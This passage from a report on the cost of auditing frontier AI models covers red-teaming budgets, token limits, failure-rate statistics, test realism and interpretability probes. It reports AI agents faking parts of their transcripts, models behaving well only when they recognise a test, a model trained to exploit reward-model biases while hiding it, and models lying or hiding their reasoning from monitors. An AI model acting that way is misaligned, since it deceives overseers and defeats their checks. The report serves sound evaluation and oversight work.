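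Cheaper trials have given a different answer from the Boston one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to solve biology problems on a computer. Those with AI did better than those with only the internet, and better than experts. In a UK AI Security Institute study, novices with AI had nearly five times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment. These results are compatible with the Boston one, because a model can help someone write a good plan that they then can't carry out. Participants in both groups in Boston also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But an auditor who could afford only a computer-based trial would have been much more worried than one who could afford a laboratory trial.

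The trial was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after it ended. METR therefore proposes running such trials about every six months, separately from product launches, with several models in each. At the same price, that would cost $3.8 million a year. METR sees the shortage of people who can run such trials, especially in operations, as a bigger obstacle than money.

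It also warns that the next trials will be harder to run, because they must test whether AI helps experts. Experts are harder to recruit and much more expensive. If the participants in Boston had been specialists at $150 an hour, their pay alone would have been $3.4 million.

### What a small red-team costs

Most audits will have to be much smaller. The table estimates the cost of testing one model's ability to help with biological weapons and its safeguards against doing so. In the low case, testers reuse existing questions and stop attacking the safeguards after five days. In the high case, they write new questions and spend eight person-weeks on the attack. The person-days are assumptions, based where possible on the times above.

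| Step | Who does it | Low case (person-days) | High case (person-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | Biosecurity specialist | 3 | 15 |
| Writing or adapting tasks | Biologist, machine learning engineer | 10 | 60 |
| Elicitation | Machine learning engineer | 5 | 20 |
| Attacking safeguards | Specialist red-teamer | 5 | 40 |
| Grading and checking | Biologist | 5 | 25 |
| Writing up and management | Whole team | 7 | 30 |
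| Total | | 35 | 190 |
| Day rate | | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Cost | | $42,000 | $456,000 |

The low day rate is eight hours at the $150 an hour that METR assumes, and the high one is eight hours at the $300 used earlier. Over a year of 1,800 hours, these rates come to $270,000 and $540,000. Neither includes tokens, secure access, new human baselines or an uplift trial.

The number of days worked affects the cost more than the day rate does. The low case at the high day rate would cost $84,000, while the high case at the low rate would cost $228,000. An auditor who wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut days. The easiest to cut are those spent writing new tasks and attacking safeguards, because a report based on old questions and a short attack looks much the same to outsiders.

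Even an auditor who can afford the high case may not have time for it. Five people would need nearly eight weeks, longer than evaluators usually get before a release. Ten people could do it in four, if ten suitable people were free at once. These hours cover only biology. To test the same model for cyberattacks, the auditor could keep the machine learning engineers and perhaps some of the managers, but would have to find and pay a second set of specialists for nearly everything else.

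## Computing costs and how many test runs are enough

The red-teaming estimates above leave out tokens. For a model that answers written questions, tokens cost very little. They become a serious expense when the model works as an agent for hours, or when the auditor wants to show that a failure is rare. The computing bill for one model is:

tasks × repeats × (tokens per run × price per token + cost of grading a run)

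A run is one attempt at one task. Auditors repeat tasks because a model's output is partly random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### From four cents to $2,600 a run

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). According to *TraceBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7 cost $0.30 and $1.20. An auditor can't save money by switching to a cheaper model, because the audit has to test a particular one.

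At Opus 4.6's prices, a 500-token question with a 1,500-token answer costs four cents. Asking 280 such questions ten times each would cost $112, about as much as 40 minutes of an expert's time at $175 an hour.

An agent costs far more because it calls the model again after every action, and each call normally includes everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on preparing neuroscience data for reuse, a typical run with Claude Code took 56 minutes, 180 steps and 12 million tokens. At Opus 4.6's full input price, 12 million tokens cost $60, or 1,500 times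 as much as the written question.

Caching reduces this cost a lot. The developer stores the part of the conversation its servers have already processed and charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If nearly all the input came from the cache, the same run would cost closer to $6.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) reports the best-documented cost of testing agents, about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. The total is based on token prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost three times as much per token as Opus 4.6 does in *TraceBench*.

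The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling, but auditors of frontier models have to test the newest models, which are getting more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on those benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and wrote more while reasoning.

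The 2026 figures vary widely. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI assistants, uses about 1,000 short runs per model, at an estimated $50 to $500. The estimates look low for some models, since the stated number of tokens would cost $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the listed prices. Cyber security tests cost more per run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent about $10 a run on average, and never more than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Large software projects cost the most. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, and a run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. According to The Decoder, METR allowed up to $10,000 a run in a study of how well agents could improve a heavily optimized program.

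The $60,000 for tokens in the hypothetical $450,000 audit would pay for 6,000 of AISI's cyber runs but only 23 runs at $2,600.

The software around the model also affects the cost of an audit. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, gives results for two agents on a web-browsing benchmark. One cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while the other, with different software and a different model, cost $171 and completed 42 percent. An auditor who pays more doesn't necessarily get a better measure of what the model can do.

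Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, but it can cost more than the run when another model has to read the work. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate machine learning papers, cost about $400 a paper to run with OpenAI's o1 model. The EvalEval article puts grading at $66 a paper with a small model as the judge, or about $830 with o1. Using the better judge would raise the total from about $466 a paper to about $1,230.

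### Runs that stop too early

Most evaluators limit spending by stopping each run after a fixed number of tokens. Many coding benchmarks limit each run to around $1 to $10, according to Epoch AI, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. A model that fails under such a limit may simply have run out of tokens. About 8 percent of AISI's cyber tasks had no successful run until the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

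Low token limits mostly affect long tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the number of tokens agents need for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

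The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can change the result of an audit. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing cyber tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a law set extra requirements for models that can do eight hours of expert work, the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on the auditor's token budget. The law would therefore have to specify that budget too.

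Raising the token limit improves scores on some tests but not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five without. The study's 23,880 runs could use a maximum of about 330 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion in the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Scores on advanced mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual limits. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model leveled off within the usual limit, so an auditor could stop there without losing anything. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

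AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing the token limit by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the limit is very low, few attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success until the extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. This method finds the most economical limit, but hackers working for a government may not care about saving money, so an auditor worried about them should spend more.

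### Three thousand runs without a failure

Capability tests check whether a model can do something at all, and a few successes are enough to show that it can. Many safety claims are about how rarely a model does something, such as deleting a user's files without permission, and testing these claims takes many more runs.

Suppose the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

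(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this bound for problems a model never solved in 128 attempts. The model's true success rate on such a problem could still be as high as 2.3 percent, and the approximation 3/128 gives the same figure.

To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs, an auditor needs 3,000 runs without a failure, and to show that it fails less than once in a million runs, the auditor needs 3 million.

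| Type of run | Cost per run | 3,000 runs (1 in 1,000) | 3 million runs (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | $0.04 | $120 | $120,000 |
| Short agent task | $2 | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Cyber task with up to 50 million tokens | $10 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 14-hour software project | $251 | $753,000 | $753 million |
| 19-day software project | $2,600 | $7.8 million | $7.8 billion |

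An auditor can afford to show that a short agent task fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million is affordable only for written questions, and even that rate may be too high. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would still have up to 100 failures a day.

These numbers of runs are minimums, which are enough only if the model never fails during the test and the grader would catch any failure. If one failure turns up, the auditor needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim of one in 1,000. Even a model that fails once in 10,000 runs, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. If the grader misses half of all failures, the auditor needs 6,000 runs with no detected failures.

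Test runs may not be independent. To get 3,000 runs, an auditor will probably write 300 tasks and run each ten times, but ten runs of the same task give less information than one run each of ten different tasks. The EvalEval article gives an example from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, where an agent's score can fall from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when it has to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success, the second score would be below 2 percent. The actual score is higher because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

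The standard correction for this in survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and a ρ of 0.5, 3,000 runs give about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 180. Writing more tasks would fix this, but that takes experts' time.

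The tasks must also resemble the requests the model will get in use. The calculation therefore doesn't hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't pick requests at random. After a refusal, they change the wording and try again, and once they find a version that works, they can reuse and share it. A model could pass 3,000 randomly chosen requests and still comply with one particular harmful prompt every time. The seven-hour jailbreak that the UK institute's expert found would probably never have turned up in a random sample of any affordable size. For misuse, the number of hours a skilled attacker needs is a more useful measure than a failure rate.

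Too few runs can also produce false alarms. On a task a model passes half the time, 100 independent runs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on its own answers, and a test with too few questions made its refusal rate for harmful requests appear to drop by 10 points. The drop wasn't real, and the control needed to catch the mistake cost $2.

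### Paying for realism

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Models can often tell the difference, so a clean result may only show that the model behaves well when it recognizes a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues measured how much more realistic an auditor can make tests by using extra computing.

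They used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model audits another. The auditing model follows a short written scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the tested model uses a tool. In a plain audit, each turn takes one call to the auditing model and one to the tested model. The more realistic version takes 32 calls a turn. The auditing model drafts four possible messages and revises each one twice, using feedback from a copy of the tested model, which then compares the drafts in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use.

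To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which looked more real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model tested | Cost of a plain audit | Cost of a realistic audit | Plain audit chosen as more real | Realistic audit chosen as more real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 10% | 26% |
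| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 14% | 23% |

The audits became 18 to 29 times as expensive, but Opus 4.8 still picked out the real conversation 93 percent of the time. The test probably overstates the problem, since a model that can spot an audit when asked may not do so unprompted. Even so, the gain is small for the added cost on the two models that are best at detecting audits.

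A second technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code instead of an imitation. On coding scenarios, this raised the share for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 percent, but the other four models gained 3 percentage points or less. Combining DISH with the revised messages worked better than either alone on these scenarios and brought GPT-5.5 to 9 percent.

The experiments on revised messages cost about $160,000 and those on DISH about $44,000. These are upper estimates, because the researchers left out caching discounts for most of the work. Producing the audits cost about $91,000 for revised messages and $10,000 for DISH, while judging their realism cost $59,000 and $33,000. Judging was expensive because the judge compared each audit with 20 real conversations and had to read both texts every time. In the main experiment, producing an audit cost about $15 on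 average and judging it another $10. For DISH, judging cost more than three times as much as producing the audits, because the researchers also judged the same audits many times to check their results.

An auditor who adopts the method doesn't have to repeat all these experiments. Running the study's 149 scenarios once on Opus 4.8 would cost about $5,000 for realistic audits, which use revised messages, compared with $215 for plain audits. But 3,000 realistic audits, enough to put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate of a failure, would cost about $100,000.

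Small technical mistakes can be just as expensive. The researchers' code put a caching marker in the wrong place, so the developer charged full price or more for text it could have reused from the cache. Each audit of Sonnet 4.6 actually cost $38 instead of the $19 in the table, and each audit of Opus 4.8 cost $79 instead of $34.

When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer plain audits, with up to 235 turns instead of 30, they found more concerning behavior than with the realistic ones. The realistic audits also drifted further from their assigned scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5. The researchers recommend the longer audits for finding as much bad behavior as possible, and the realistic ones when the auditor suspects that the model is behaving well only because it recognizes the test. They also point out that a copy of the tested model helps write the test, which could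 give a deceptive model a chance to interfere, though they saw no sign of this.

### Where cheaper tests lose accuracy

The simplest way to save money is to use fewer tasks, which works well for written questions. The EvalEval article describes a study that cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another project replaced a set of 14,000 questions with 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2 percent.

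Benchmarks for agents are harder to shorten, because they have fewer tasks and each result depends on the agent's software as well as the model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. If a fraction p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when half of them pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Running one agent through the full benchmarks cost roughly $800, and the shorter versions cut that by about $450.

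The shortened benchmarks ranked agents well but were worse at predicting their actual scores. Even in the hardest comparison, with agents built on unfamiliar software, the best selection methods ordered about 90 percent of pairs of agents correctly. But the share of the variation in full scores that the shortened benchmarks explained (R²) fell from 0.90 in the easiest comparison to 0.65 with unfamiliar software and 0.54 when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

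That makes the method useful for choosing between products but risky for a safety audit. An auditor usually needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can't be determined from its rank. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, where a dangerous new ability would first appear. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after any large jump in ability.

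A random sample avoids this bias but is less precise. A full run of the coding benchmark LoopsBench can cost $11,354, so *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) ran a quarter of the tasks, chosen at random within each level of difficulty. That saves about $8,500 if cost is proportional to the number of tasks, but it roughly doubles the margin of error.

Auditors can also use the results so far to decide what to run next. A shorter version of HELM tests every model cheaply, then spends more only on the best ones. In a safety audit, the auditor could give every task a small token budget and continue only the runs that haven't succeeded. When testing for rare failures, the auditor can stop once there are enough to reject the company's claim. If a company claims that its model fails once in 1,000 runs but it really fails once in 100, the first failure will appear after about 100 runs on average,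 which costs $200 at $2 a run. Showing that a good model is safe still costs the full $6,000.

Checking tasks for faults before running them also helps, because a faulty task wastes money on every repeat and every model. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent did this for about $0.60 a task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The check is worth doing whenever a run costs more than a few dollars.

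Reusing old runs costs almost nothing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished cybersecurity runs as if each had stopped at $0.80, which showed how the models would have scored on a smaller budget, though this method can't show how they would have scored on a larger one. Xu and colleagues got eleven measurements of the same untrained model for free, because each experiment had started by testing it. The EvalEval article argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the shortened benchmarks together. That seems too optimistic, since by the article's own figures shortening an agent benchmark already cuts its cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing runs avoids dropping tasks, but the results apply only to the version of the model that produced them, and the auditor has to trust whoever ran the tests.

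## Interpretability audits and what deeper access buys

The tests described so far judge a model by what it writes and does, and the inquiry into OpenAI's agents relied on the same kind of evidence. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. Henry also searched METR's 91 pages for the word "activation", which refers to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and didn't find it. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during the incident, and afterward nobody could run the model to get them.

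An interpretability audit reads a model's activations directly. If the developer records them as the model runs, an agent that later edits its own transcript does not change that record.

### From activations to a tested explanation

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The auditor runs text through the model and saves the activations from one or more layers. This requires white-box access, so the company has to hand over the weights or run the auditor's code on its own machines.

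The auditor then needs a tool to interpret the activations. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. To build a lie detector, an auditor collects replies already labeled honest or dishonest and trains the probe to tell them apart. Another tool, a dictionary of features, requires no labels. It breaks the activations down into a very large number of recurring patterns, and a person or another model names each pattern by reading the passages where it is strongest. The auditor can therefore find properties that nobody thought to build a probe for.

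In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train two copies of the audited model together. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation and the rebuilt version ĥ. The versions in the study recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

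All these tools produce hypotheses, which the auditor still has to test. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

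A stronger test changes the activations themselves, which researchers call steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the tool indicated that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and took the difference Δ. They then replaced the model's activation h with

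h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

Steering can also change the result of a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, which is what an auditor with black-box access would have reported. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

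### Labels once, readings every time

Some of these costs arise once per model. The auditor has to write software to extract the activations, train a dictionary or a describing tool, and name the features. Other costs recur with every transcript, because someone has to extract its activations, read the results and test any hypothesis. The auditor can reuse labeled examples on later models, but generally has to retrain the probe because each new model has different activations.

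The best-documented price comparison is in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers were training Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to correct its own false statements. Every attempt needed a score, which meant 32,768 scores at each of 300 steps, or 9.8 million in all. Having a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check each attempt with a web search would have cost $344,064, at $35 per 1,000 searches. The researchers instead used probes on Gemma's activations, which cost about $3,818 for 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each.

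Each judgment therefore cost 3.5 cents with the judge and about 0.04 cents with the probes. The judge's figure is a low estimate because it includes the search fees but not the judge's tokens. The probes' figure leaves out the cost of building them, which included training them on labels from the judge. In a side experiment, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma directly on the labeled data for the scoring probes, and the length of that training implies about 176,000 examples. At one search each, the labels cost another $6,200. With that cost included, the probes were about 34 times cheaper than the judge.

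This study priced the 9.8 million judgments needed to score a training run, but few audits need nearly that many. To check 3,000 runs, an auditor would pay $105 in search fees for the judge, compared with $6,200 for labels before using the probe. At these prices, the probe becomes cheaper after about 178,000 judgments. Probes are therefore a good way to save money on monitoring a product used by millions of people or searching huge logs, but a poor way to save on a single round of tests.

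The probes also made mistakes. They caught 61 percent of false claims, and 88 percent of their alarms were correct. A typical response contained about 63 factual claims, of which about 16 were false, and the 88 percent figure depends on false claims being that common. The probes wrongly flagged about 2.6 percent of true claims, so if only one claim in 1,000 were false, 100,000 claims would produce about 61 correct alarms and 2,600 wrong ones. Checking those alarms by hand at two minutes each would take about 89 hours and cost $15,500 at $175 an hour. Sending them to the judge would cost $93. Prasad and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which the expensive judge handles the cases where the probe is unsure. This approach works for facts that a judge can look up, but a web search can't show whether a model meant to deceive someone.

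Labeling dictionaries has become much cheaper. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a current model, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated the cost of automatically describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an old and very small model. The table gives its estimate along with costs for the describing tool. The tool costs are based on the same processor price of $2.40 an hour and on Opus 4.6's August 2026 price of $25 per million output tokens.

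| Item | How often | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 1.5 million dictionary features | Once per model | EleutherAI's estimates for two AI labelers; earlier methods cost about $200,000 | $1,300 to $8,500 |
| Training the describing tool for a 27-billion-parameter model | Once per model | 16 processors for 1.5 days, after a first round of ordinary training | $1,400 |
| Describing 50 activations from a transcript | Every transcript | About 500 tokens each | $0.63 |
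| Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript | Every transcript | About 500 tokens each | $125 |

Training would cost far more for a frontier model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the cost may be prohibitive for some. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to use may also have to train several tools. In one experiment, a tool trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the cause of the model's misbehavior, while tools trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only the symptoms.

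The larger problem is the cost of reading the activations. If describing each activation takes 500 tokens, describing all of a three-million-token transcript would cost $37,500. The 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry would have cost about $49 million if they averaged that length, whereas the inquiry used $400,000 in credits. An auditor therefore has to choose a few passages to examine closely, usually by reading the text first.

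### The model that flattered its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes an exercise in which auditors had to find an objective that had been planted in a model without being told what it was. Anthropic has since reused the exercise, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model works. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score another model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, like a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

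To succeed, an auditor had to find the objective behind these oddities, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known errors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it seems, because the successful team also had the training data, and later work suggests that the data mattered more. When AI agents repeated the exercise, a feature dictionary helped only if its builders had trained it on the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a dictionary may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. An ordinary search of the right part of the training data worked very well and doesn't require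 access to activations.

A real audit may not turn up an incriminating document. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data that causes a problem may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible. Without access to the training data, AI auditors using the describing tool found the hidden objective 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those using other tools.

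### The exchange rate between access, data and computing

The 2025 exercise compared whole packages of access, so it couldn't show how much each part helped. Goyal and colleagues (November 2026) trained probes to carry out three audit tasks and separately varied how deep into the model each probe's access went, how many queries or transcripts the probe had, and how many parameters the probe contained. They ran each combination 64 times.

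The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next level added the model's confidence in its output, and each level after that added a hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output. A company can often supply the confidence scores through an ordinary API, but reading the hidden layers requires white-box access.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries each. More queries and larger probes reduced the error much more than deeper access did. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. With n yes-or-no answers split evenly between two groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most 1/√n. An auditor who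 wants a standard error of 0.01 needs 10,000 answers, which would cost $400 at the four cents a question calculated earlier.

The second task was to detect a company that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A probe given only the prediction did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Accuracy rose when the researchers added the confidence score and the last hidden layer, and rose again when they added the layer nearest the input, which probably retains the most information about what the model actually received. More data can't replace deeper access here, because the predictions contain no trace of the cheating.

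The third task used four language models with downloadable weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe had to detect the model's lies. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

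With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probes averaged 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, they averaged 0.90, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output.

| Task and measure | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
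| Fairness gap (error) | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smaller probes | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Cheating company (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies of a familiar type (AUROC) | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |
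| Lies of a new type (AUROC) | Sometimes helps, sometimes hurts | Usually lowers it slightly when the probe sees hidden layers | Adds 0.03 |

The cost of making up for limited access with more data depends on who labels the data. If a company refuses to share a hidden layer and the auditor compensates by labeling 2,900 more transcripts, the labels cost about $42,000 at five minutes each and $175 an hour, and the lie detector is still slightly worse. If another model can label reliably for 3.5 cents each, the same labels cost about $100. How well more data replaces access also varies between models. More data made up for the missing layers on Mistral's model, while Gemma's replies contained enough evidence of lying that a probe with only the text scored 0.91. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

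When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model facing a harmful request deliberately picked a different answer from its usual one, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.49, no better than chance. Training on more than about 560 transcripts made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because they became too specialized. Since all the training lies came from models told to deceive, the probes may partly have learned to detect the instruction. An auditor looking for a model that deceives people on its own initiative has no labeled examples of that behavior and would have to hope that the probe transfers.

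The first two tasks are also very different from a frontier audit. Each audited classifier had 865 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes, and the largest probes had over 200 times as many. A frontier auditor's tools are usually far smaller than the model. The cheating company also used a simple method, returning genuine activations for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect convincing fake activations to be harder to produce than fake outputs, but they didn't test a company that tried to produce them.

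This study also uses "computing" narrowly, to mean the size of the probe, and even the largest probe costs almost nothing to run. The finding that more computing rarely helps with lies therefore doesn't apply to the token budgets in the previous section. The charts comparing resources also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, but a real auditor wouldn't know which of the 64 probes was best.

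### How much weight the evidence can bear

Descriptions in plain English are easy to read, and also easy to believe too readily. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on a small Qwen model. The tool's training starts from another model's guesses about what the audited model might be thinking. When the experimenters replaced these with entirely implausible guesses, the finished tool rebuilt activations nearly as well as before, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are true. (The tool coped better when the starting guesses merely included some irrelevant statements.)

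Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report false statements from their tool. It sometimes adds details that aren't in the text, such as a specific historical source. An auditor can catch these errors by checking the text, but can't check statements about the model's reasoning that way. The researchers trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighboring tokens, and try to confirm important findings with another method.

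The evidence for the tool is better on some questions than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for evaluation awareness that the model hadn't put into words. They took 50 activations from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the tool's 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The tool found signs of awareness in 16 percent of tests of destructive coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected anything, in 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. There is good evidence that the tool measures something real, because the measured rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward recognizing tests, fell when they steered it away, and generally fell when they made the tests more realistic.

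The tool doesn't give an exact rate of test awareness, because examining 100 activations instead of 50 would produce more positives. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the sample of 50 missed the relevant passages. Still, at about 63 cents a transcript, an auditor can learn which tests the model is most likely to recognize as tests before paying $34 for each realistic one.

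A clean result from these tools is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective and uses a method that would find it 15 percent of the time. If the method finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability falls only to 8.6 percent:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

The companies' own researchers have lowered their ambitions. During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems (Nanda and colleagues). Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026, toward safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't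 consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

The same update gives a reason to keep paying for them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that continues, audits that rely only on text will miss more each year, and an auditor who waits until the tools are fully reliable may have little useful text left by then.

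### What a regulator could ask for now

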